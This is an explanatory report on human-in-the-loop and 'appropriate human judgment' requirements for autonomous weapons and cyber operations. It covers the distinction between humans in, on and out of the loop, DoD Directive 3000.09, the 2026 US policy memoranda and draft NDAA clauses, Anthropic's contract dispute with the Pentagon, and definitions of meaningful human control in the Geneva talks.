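# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Lethal and Cyber Decisions

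## What it means to require a human decision

A human-in-the-loop requirement forbids a machine to take some action until a person has approved it. The phrase comes from control engineering, where it distinguished systems with a human operator from fully automatic ones. In military affairs, the requirement usually concerns lethal force and means that a person, rather than software, must decide to strike a particular target. A looser version applies to cyber operations, in which software breaks into, disrupts or defends computer networks. Governments have met in Geneva for more than a dozen years to discuss rules for autonomous weapons but have not agreed on a treaty.

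Speed makes a requirement for human decisions hard to meet. Guns that intercept rockets have seconds to fire, network defences can act before an analyst has read the alert, and AI can now write and alter the software inside both faster than people can review it. Whether a legal rule can keep a human decision in place under these conditions depends largely on which decision it requires. Many people make decisions between an engineer's first sketch of a weapon and the moment it hits a target, and "human in the loop" usually refers to only one of those decisions.

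### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning "killer robots", sorted robotic weapons along these lines.

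The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop, "human-supervised" autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that this term covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. "Semi-autonomous" also only loosely matches a human in the loop. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets, but an operator who selects a group of vehicles has not approved a hit on any particular one.

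In a kind of drone strike now familiar from the war in Ukraine, an operator flies a small attack drone by video link, sees a truck, and locks the guidance software onto it. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a post on a law-of-war blog at West Point, describes strikes like this, in which human involvement often ends at lock-on. Whether the operator was in the loop throughout depends on whether the loop ends with the choice of target or continues until impact. The operator chose the truck, but could not have called off the strike if a bus had pulled alongside after the link was cut.

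Older weapons raise the same problem. Whether the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, has a human in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the missile's release. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes how the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it.

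Experienced people disagree about when a human counts as "in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which an army lawyer argues for dropping the phrase altogether, cites two opposing views. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. James Baker, in a 2020 book on AI and national security, held that a human is always in the loop, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. The first of Baker's two reasons weakens to the extent that AI writes the code.

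In a hypothetical automated defence of a military network, software watches the traffic for patterns that match an intrusion. When it finds one, it cuts off the infected computer and blocks the address from which the attack seems to come, within a fraction of a second. An analyst sees each block on a screen and can undo it. That looks like a human on the loop, but the analyst can act only after the block has taken effect. If the blocked address also carried a hospital's traffic, the harm would occur before the analyst could respond. In a sense, the colleague who wrote the blocking rule a month earlier decided on every block that followed.

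Requiring a person to act before a weapon fires does not ensure that the person makes a meaningful decision. The US Army's C-RAM guns detect, track and shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target. The operator has so little time that a former operator, quoted by DiNapoli, spoke of someone who "just presses the button". Some commentators therefore consider the operator out of the loop, despite the formal role in it. Human Rights Watch similarly classed a weapon supervised by a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the oversight is too limited to matter. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, doubts that a person on the loop will ordinarily have the means to pause, question and stop a running system, as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, was able to do.

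DiNapoli also objects that the phrase reflects thinking that starts with the machine's task and then looks for somewhere to put the human. That is fair, but the labels still work for one specified action, because the system either waits for a person before taking it or does not. A rule that uses the labels therefore has to name the action, which few people who use the phrase in public do.

### From design to impact

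Long before the operator saw the truck, engineers had decided what the drone could recognise. They chose its sensors, its training images and, if the drone can find targets by itself, its target profile, the generalised description (a shape, a heat signature, a speed) that triggers an attack. They also designed the screen, which determined whether the operator would see how uncertain a match was and have a way to abort the strike. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* places the start of human control at this design stage, because a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, whatever its later users intend.

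Next, testers decide whether the drone works well enough and in which conditions, such as in snow, under jamming, or against an enemy who disguises trucks. No test programme covers everything, so somebody also has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

Lawyers then conduct a weapons review, a legal examination of a new or changed weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Software that only finds or ranks targets can go without this review. DiNapoli describes three systems from a 2020 American demonstration: one compiled sensor data, one turned the data into target coordinates and one paired targets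 with weapons. Directive 3000.09 did not apply to any of them because none was a weapon system.

A commander decides whether to deploy the drone, where, for how long, against what kinds of target and under which rules of engagement. Just Security argues that these constraints can matter more than a last-minute intervention.

The next stage is target selection. In the six-step cycle that American doctrine sets out for planned strikes, the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and match capabilities to them, the commander decides, forces carry out the decision, and the results are assessed. An unplanned target such as the truck goes through a compressed version. AI is already used at this stage. Press reports describe an Israeli system, Habsora or "the Gospel", that recommended bombing targets in Gaza to human analysts. Even if an analyst approves every target, the analyst is choosing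 from a list that software drew up.

The last decision point is the engagement, when the operator can lock on or hold off, and can break off the attack while the link lasts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists among an attacker's legal duties that of cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it. An operator whose link is jammed still has that duty but can't carry it out. Operators also get tired, have too much to watch, and work with whatever screen the engineers gave them, which is why Just Security concludes that in some ways they have the least control of anyone in the chain. An autonomous weapon system removes the human decision from the last two points, the selection of the specific target and the engagement, so human control depends more on the earlier decisions, which people still make.

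A cyber operation follows a similar path. Developers write a tool, testers test it, lawyers review it if their government treats it as a weapon, and a commander authorises the operation. Operators then gain access, choose which machines to affect and trigger the effect. One decision is specific to networks, because military and civilian systems are so often connected. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions* suggests that attackers assess those connections and the secondary effects of an attack, which somebody must do before the code runs. In the automated network defence, once someone has set the blocking rules, the software may act without any further human decision. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyberspace capabilities, autonomous or not.

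### Whom the law of armed conflict addresses

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three basic rules for attacks. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and attackers may not target fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take steps to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the less harmful means, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

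Article 57 of Additional Protocol I assigns the central precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the drafting conference, the Swiss delegation complained that this wording might burden junior officers with a responsibility that belongs higher up (Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*). Most delegations nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians.

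The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that human decisions are needed because states and armed groups are abstractions that can obey the law only through the people who act for them. Whether a building is a military objective also depends on circumstances and values that are hard to reduce to a formula, and a person who judges this wrongly can be held accountable afterwards.

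The ICRC concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon system begins at activation, because the system selects its targets after activation and the last human assessment has to come before that. The commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. *Possible challenges to IHL due to increasing degrees of autonomy* (2015), by the campaign group Article 36, holds that people must apply the rules to each attack individually. On the ICRC's reading, a single activation may start many attacks, and the commander has to judge them all together.

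Jensen disputes the premise, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks machines may one day perform it as well as people or better. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who argued in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end in itself. No article of the protocol explicitly requires a human to judge each target. But someone must bear the duty in Article 57, and Jensen reads "plan or decide" to include those who order autonomous weapons into battle. Both sides therefore agree that the commander who sends the weapon bears the duty. They disagree about whether the commander may fulfill it by relying on a machine's analysis. The answer depends partly on how good that analysis is, which nobody can determine by reading the treaty.

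### Present, able to judge, answerable

A rule that requires "a human decision" may require that a person be present, that the person be able to judge, or that the person be accountable. It is easy to meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

A requirement that a human be present is the easiest to satisfy. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on meets it. DiNapoli lists nine roles that a human in the loop may play, taken from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. They range from substantial roles, such as correcting errors or stopping the system in an emergency, to slight ones, such as a "warm body" who is there to preserve a job. Any of the nine would satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

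To exercise judgment, a person needs information about the target and the weapon, time to think, and real power to refuse. Peter Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asks for much the same thing, a trained and well-informed human with sufficient time to deliberate. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, goes further and wants the person to actually use that ability, since someone may have all the equipment of control, including a kill switch, without any obligation to engage with it. He is criticizing "meaningful human control", the standard most treaty advocates propose, but his objection applies to any rule that measures control by equipment and procedures.

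Answerability can exist without either of the others. A commander who orders an overnight patrol by autonomous boats is answerable for it even while asleep. Answerability can also fall on the wrong person. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. A navy investigation blamed the crew, and the navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. But according to a press account that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A rule that requires only a person's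 presence beside a fast weapon creates the same problem.

### Approval one by one, or in advance

There are two main ways to meet a requirement for a human decision. Under individual approval, a person decides on each strike, cyber action or software change. Advance authorisation means that a person decides beforehand which targets, area, time, effects and stopping conditions apply, and the system may then act within those limits without approval for each action. Warships with the American Aegis air-defence system already use advance authorisation. The commander selects among prepared doctrines that allow different degrees of autonomy for different threats, and does not approve every interception.

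The advantage of individual approval is that the person sees the actual case. A Lieber Institute post observes that this approval depends on a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. When time and attention run out, the approver is still present and answerable but can no longer judge, which the post describes as "laundering" the machine's judgment through a human signature.

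Advance authorisation requires foresight rather than any of those three things at the moment of the strike. The ICRC would accept it only for targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and impact, such as enemy missiles, military radars and warships. The truck fails that test because it is a civilian object until someone puts it to military use, and it may become one again an hour later. People's status is even harder to predict, since a soldier can surrender while a drone is on its way. The network defence is easier to authorise in advance, provided that the limits confine the software to machines its owners control and make every block expire unless an analyst renews it.

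Both methods work poorly when the software changes. An operator who approves strikes one by one has learned when to trust the system's matches, and an update can make that experience useless. A commander who authorises strikes in advance relies on tests of a particular version. If an AI later rewrites the target-recognition code, the authorisation covers a weapon that nobody has tested, unless someone tests it again and renews the authorisation.

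## Appropriate human judgment in United States rules on lethal force

The main American rule on human control of weapons is a Pentagon policy, not a statute. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, and a weapon can comply with the directive while selecting and striking all its targets without a person approving any of them individually.

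### What the standard requires

The directive sets out how an autonomous weapon system gets approved for use. If it required a person's consent for every strike, no autonomous weapon could comply. The standard must therefore allow people to exercise judgment before a strike, for instance when a commander chooses the area and hours of a mission.

The key phrase is loose in other ways too. It requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but it does not require anyone to exercise it. A separate paragraph of the directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The judgment can also be one that a commander made hours earlier and far from the weapon. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", though it defines terms as minor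 as "operating state".

There is a reasonable case for leaving "appropriate" undefined. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds and a drone that hunts vehicles across a province need different amounts of human attention, and one fixed level would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone. But without a definition, an engineer or lawyer who suspects that a design leaves too little to human judgment has no threshold to cite.

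The directive is more exact about operating limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Together, these provisions describe advance authorisation, though the directive does not use that term.

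A commander might send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, over a ten-kilometre square for two hours to destroy air-defence radars. Nobody approves the individual strikes, but the weapon can still meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" if tests show that it recognises radars reliably and if it stops at the boundary and after two hours. The directive also does not rule out using the weapon against ammunition trucks. Officials reviewing it would have to ask whether its design accounts for the risk to civilian trucks, and the commander would still have to obey the law of war, but the standard itself sets no specific limit for either of them.

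Only the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes a human choice of target or specific target group. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank. A missile fired at the formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent to find any tank of that model is autonomous. The definition also includes missiles that lock on after launch, if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets, so even a semi-autonomous missile may hit something that nobody chose.

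### Scope, exemptions and waivers

The directive applies to the Pentagon's organisations, including the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It does not apply to the CIA or to a foreign army that buys an American weapon, although such sales go through a separate approval process. It covers weapons from design to use, and both lethal and non-lethal force.

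Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or any system that is not a weapon. Some of these exclusions make sense because a person controls the munition throughout. The exclusion of mines is harder to explain that way, since a mine goes off without anyone deciding to hit the person or vehicle that triggers it. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons, such as target-finding software, matters most for AI.

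Autonomous weapons that fall under the directive normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check that testing has confirmed this, that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or its use, and that lawyers have completed their review. A substantially modified weapon needs both approvals again.

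Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

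The two defensive exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment and not people. A ship's guns may therefore shoot down missiles autonomously under human supervision without the three officials' approval, but a system that fired at approaching swimmers would need it. All four exempt kinds must still meet the judgment standard, but they are fielded through ordinary acquisition procedures.

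In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of one of the officials who conduct it. The judgment standard appears in a different paragraph and still applies, but the waiver removes the main check on it, because the senior review is where officials outside the weapon's own programme verify that the standard has been met. Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version of the standard as deputy secretary, and a successor could approve a different one without a vote in Congress.

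### The documents of 2026

The directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" remained in force after the Pentagon issued a memo on AI in January 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, the memo dropped the requirement, but a memo can omit a standard without repealing it. In June, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV still described the standard as current policy. By then the president had ordered an update to the directive, which would have made little sense if the memo had already repealed it. The omission may instead indicate a change of priorities.

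The same Bloomberg report revealed that the Pentagon had approved an unannounced revision of joint targeting doctrine in April. This doctrine is the official procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at, and its latest public edition dates from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

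In this report's terms, the doctrine forecasts a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and perhaps out of it. This changes what officers will expect, plan and train for, but it does not authorise any weapon, and the directive already permits weapons that act under supervision. The doctrine also warns that AI-enhanced decisions raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use.

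A Pentagon official, asked about the revision, told Bloomberg that the department keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The official's answer and the disputed chapter can both be accurate, because the answer is about the present and the chapter is about the future. But the answer is hard to reconcile with warships whose Aegis defences can engage missiles without approval for each interception, unless "AI" excludes such older automation. "Critical" is also as open to interpretation as "appropriate", so an official can exclude an engagement from the promise by deciding that it is routine.

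On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war, as the administration calls the secretary of defense, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

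The memorandum sets few terms for the new directive, which must respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider AI policy. That policy calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

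The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, though its handling of the April doctrine showed that it can revise important guidance without publishing it. Meanwhile, it has been building an organisation to use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027.

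### Anthropic's attempt to set the rule by contract

A supplier can also try to make human control a condition of sale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplies AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used its tools in operations against Iran. According to the Bloomberg report, Anthropic and the Pentagon came into dispute because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

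These reasons would justify different clauses. The point about reliability is a factual claim about present models, so it would support a temporary limit that lapses once tests show that a system performs well enough. The demand that humans make the final decision could still apply however much the technology improves. It is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, because a commander who authorises a patrol area in advance has exercised judgment but has not made the final decision on each target.

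Anthropic has a good argument on reliability, since the company that trained a model is likely to know a lot about how it fails. But the Pentagon knows the weapon, the enemy and the mission, and can test the model with all three under conditions that a supplier may never see. A supplier's doubts are a strong reason to test, but a weaker reason to let the supplier make the final judgment on the results.

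NSPM-11 does not name Anthropic, but it sets out the government's case against such conditions. It argues that troops need to know their tools will work when they matter most, and that dependence on a single vendor puts this at risk. It also argues that public trust in the military rests on a chain of command that runs from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. On this view, a company that withholds its product from a lawful operation inserts itself into that chain without having been elected. The memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

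It also directs agencies, so far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with this policy. Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, since it refers to repeated conduct and allows exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. It is also unclear whether a written restriction on use counts as a "capability" to prevent use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that has given the customer a copy may only be able to object that the customer has broken the agreement.

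If the Pentagon's account is right, Anthropic's condition would have forbidden very little that the military does today. It would have mattered later, if the armed forces moved towards the autonomous systems that the April doctrine anticipates. So the dispute was largely about who may decide when to make that move. The government's strongest objection is to a private company holding that power, and this objection would not apply if Congress enacted the same limit. A contract is also a poor substitute for a law, because it binds only one customer's use of one supplier's product, and the customer can switch suppliers.

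### The Senate committee's clauses

Within days of NSPM-11, Congress took up the question in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connected the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft to Anthropic's dispute. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would turn the directive's standard into a prohibition but leave autonomous weapons lawful, so the ban is narrower than the headline suggests. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of such weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

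As a second standard, the draft requires weapons to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the committee adopted his measure amid concern that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed. A commander can be answerable for a strike without having judged it, so the new phrase does not fill the gap left by "appropriate". Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), defines the use of force as kinetic force, lethal or not. If the final act copied that definition, the responsibility requirement would not cover a purely digital attack.

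The committee's more specific clauses do more to define what the standard requires. The first requires a system to allow human operators to supervise it, whereas the directive also allows unsupervised weapons. If the clause applies to every autonomous weapon, it would rule out designs that people cannot supervise. It would not settle how many weapons one person may supervise, or whether anyone must be supervising at a given moment.

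A system must also include a method of intervention or termination. If this means that a person must be able to call off the attack at any time, the requirement rules out the drone from the previous section, whose operator locked it onto a truck just before jamming cut the link. It also rules out any missile that nobody can recall after launch. Under a looser reading, a timer or a boundary that makes the weapon break off by itself would be enough. The stricter reading would protect a bus that pulls alongside the truck, but it would also ban many weapons now in use, so a committee that favours autonomous weapons is unlikely to have intended it.

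Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control. This is straightforward for an uncrewed boat, which a sailor can steer remotely when the software malfunctions, but no person could steer an interceptor in time during the last second of its flight. The directive's requirement that a weapon stop or request operator input when it cannot keep to its limits suits fast weapons better.

The draft requires that the people in control receive adequate monitoring data, which is close to the directive's existing requirement for clear feedback on a system's status. The draft's requirement to keep records of "target selection data and logic" goes further than the directive, which calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit but does not explicitly require a record of how a weapon chose its targets. If a weapon follows written rules, an investigator could see from the record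 which rule led to the strike. If it uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, the record might contain the image, its score and the threshold for attack, and still not explain why a school bus scored as high as a missile launcher. A drone that destroys itself on impact also has to transmit its record beforehand, which is difficult under jamming. Even a partial record would help investigators tell whether the fault lay with the sensor, the software or the person who set the limits.

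Another clause requires systems to comply with international law, rules of engagement, treaties and the Pentagon's own policy. Most of this restates duties that the armed forces already have. But because the clause refers to Pentagon policy, the Pentagon could change part of what the statute would require by rewriting that policy.

The draft would write the directive's senior review into law and specify criteria for it. It would also require the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office tests weapons under realistic conditions, to ensure that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The Arms Control Association points out that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. A cut that large would make it hard for the office to take on a wider duty.

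The incident repository, which would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be the most useful addition. A weapon that locks onto an ambulance in an exercise and then loses it has harmed nobody, so the unit may have little reason to report it outside the unit. If ten units report the same fault, engineers can see that it lies in the design. The repository will work only if units report honestly, and they may not if a report mainly brings blame on the operator.

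The draft also bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. On lethal force in general, it largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) shows how difficult it is to define a "level" of human judgment. It sorts weapons into two levels based on danger: Level 1 for systems that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 for those that pose a moderate to high risk. These levels help identify which weapons need more human judgment, but they don't specify what more judgment would consist of.

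### The House text and the fate of the bill

The House Armed Services Committee would have the Pentagon write a standard, rather than put one into law as the Senate committee would. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1513 of the House committee's bill, which would require the Pentagon to update its own policies, including Directive 3000.09.

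The House text does, though, address the exclusion that matters most for AI. It covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists planning, target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to engage among the uses the text is meant to cover. Software that gives an analyst a list of buildings to bomb would fall under such a policy, even though it does not fire weapons itself. The House committee's text therefore covers an earlier and often more influential stage of the decision, but lets the Pentagon choose what people must do at that stage.

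In July, three House members from both parties proposed a rule that sounds much stricter. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), their Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means oversight alone would be enough, so a supervisor could satisfy the bill by watching a weapon act, without approving each use. Missile defence would be exempt.

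A second, stronger provision of the same bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, for five years after enactment. An analyst could not meet this requirement by rechecking the software's output. Evidence produced without AI will be hard to find once AI also sorts the satellite images, translates the intercepted calls and selects the reports that analysts see.

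None of these provisions was law at the start of December 2026. The Senate committee reported its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on 15 June. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) records that a motion to move towards debate on it failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, and that the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November. The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and committee staff then began to negotiate a compromise. In late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the committees' leaders were still finalising the compromise. In early December, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks as in their final stretch, with party leaders considering whether to attach the bill to one that funds the government.

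Both bills expire if Congress does not finish them by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate draft follows, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. That committee writes the next draft, so expiry would delay the proposal more than defeat it.

### From directive to statute

A statute would mainly change who can undo the rule. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, and a president can order it to do so within 90 days, but neither can repeal an act of Congress. The deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review in an emergency would also depend on whether the act included a waiver, and on what terms.

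A statute would also give Congress a firmer basis for enforcement. Congress can question officials about a directive, but it has less standing to insist on a particular reading because it did not write the directive. With a statute, it can require reports and withhold money until they arrive, as it does in other areas. Section 802 of the Senate bill, for example, would limit funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises how it carries out its software acquisition rules.

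A directive may be preferable to a statute because nobody can foresee how autonomous weapons will develop, and Congress amends laws slowly. A statute that required manual control of every system might accidentally outlaw a useful missile defence, and the error could last for years. The House committee's approach avoids this by making the Pentagon revise its policy while leaving the wording to the Pentagon, which can correct it quickly. But the Pentagon can also weaken the policy quickly, and the annual reviews under NSPM-11 will give it regular opportunities to do so.

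A statute also would not stop the Pentagon from proceeding with other plans. According to the memo that Vincent obtained on the Autonomous Warfare Command, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Enacting the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a definition would not make it any clearer. Pentagon officials would still decide what it means for each weapon, but they could no longer delete it.

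## Meaningful human control in international law and the Geneva talks

American policy lets officials decide how much human judgment a weapon needs. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want international law to set a firmer requirement, "meaningful human control". Broadly, they mean that a person understands the weapon, can foresee what it will do and can limit it. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

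### Two definitions of control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The group wanted every individual attack to be under such control. In its papers from that year, it asked that the people responsible know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, that a person take a positive action to start the attack, and that these people be accountable for the outcome.

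In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition of meaningful human control that can apply even when nobody is watching the weapon. According to Liu and Xu, the definition builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who runs a red light during a seizure does not meet both conditions, but one who runs it to save time does, because a stronger reason, such as a child on the crossing, would have made that driver stop.

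Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The system includes the people and procedures around the machine.

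A pressure mine fails the tracking condition because it responds only to weight. Soldiers lay it to stop enemy troops from crossing a field, but it explodes under soldiers and civilians alike, even after an armistice. It meets the tracing condition at first, because the officer who orders the minefield knows what a mine does, but that knowledge fades as units disband and lose their maps. The mine also fails Article 36's test, since nobody responsible for it knows anything about the person who sets it off. A fence and a sentry would improve tracking without any change to the mine.

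A loitering munition that homes on air-defence radars does better, because almost anything that emits this kind of signal is military equipment, which is what the commander wants to destroy. But the munition can't detect whether the radar stands in a desert or beside a block of flats, so it will attack even if residents are at risk. The commander can compensate by choosing an empty area and a short flight. The tracing condition is also met if the commander understands how the seeker behaves. The same munition can therefore be under meaningful human control on one mission and not on the next.

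The hardest case is a drone that attacks anyone who resembles its stored images of armed fighters. Its camera can detect clothes, posture and perhaps a rifle, but a farmer may also carry a rifle, and these features do not establish whether the law allows an attack on that person. Confining the drone to a smaller area helps less than it does when the targets are radars, because a soldier can surrender anywhere within seconds.

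Tracing is also harder. The commander knows the valley where the drone will fly but not why its recognition software might mistake a shovel for a gun, and the developer, who knows how the software learned, has never seen the valley. Knowing how often the drone errs would be enough for the commander if the drone had been tested in conditions like those in the valley, just as a pilot can rely on a missile without understanding its electronics.

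The Delft definition leaves open whose reasons count. A drone that carried out a commander's wish to kill prisoners would respond to that commander's reasons, and only the words "relevant" and "moral" exclude the case. A court would still have to work out from the law of war which reasons are relevant. Neither condition requires anyone to approve a strike, so a very discriminating autonomous weapon could meet the definition even though a crude one with a hurried operator could fail it. Guaranteeing a human decision on each target would therefore require a stricter rule.

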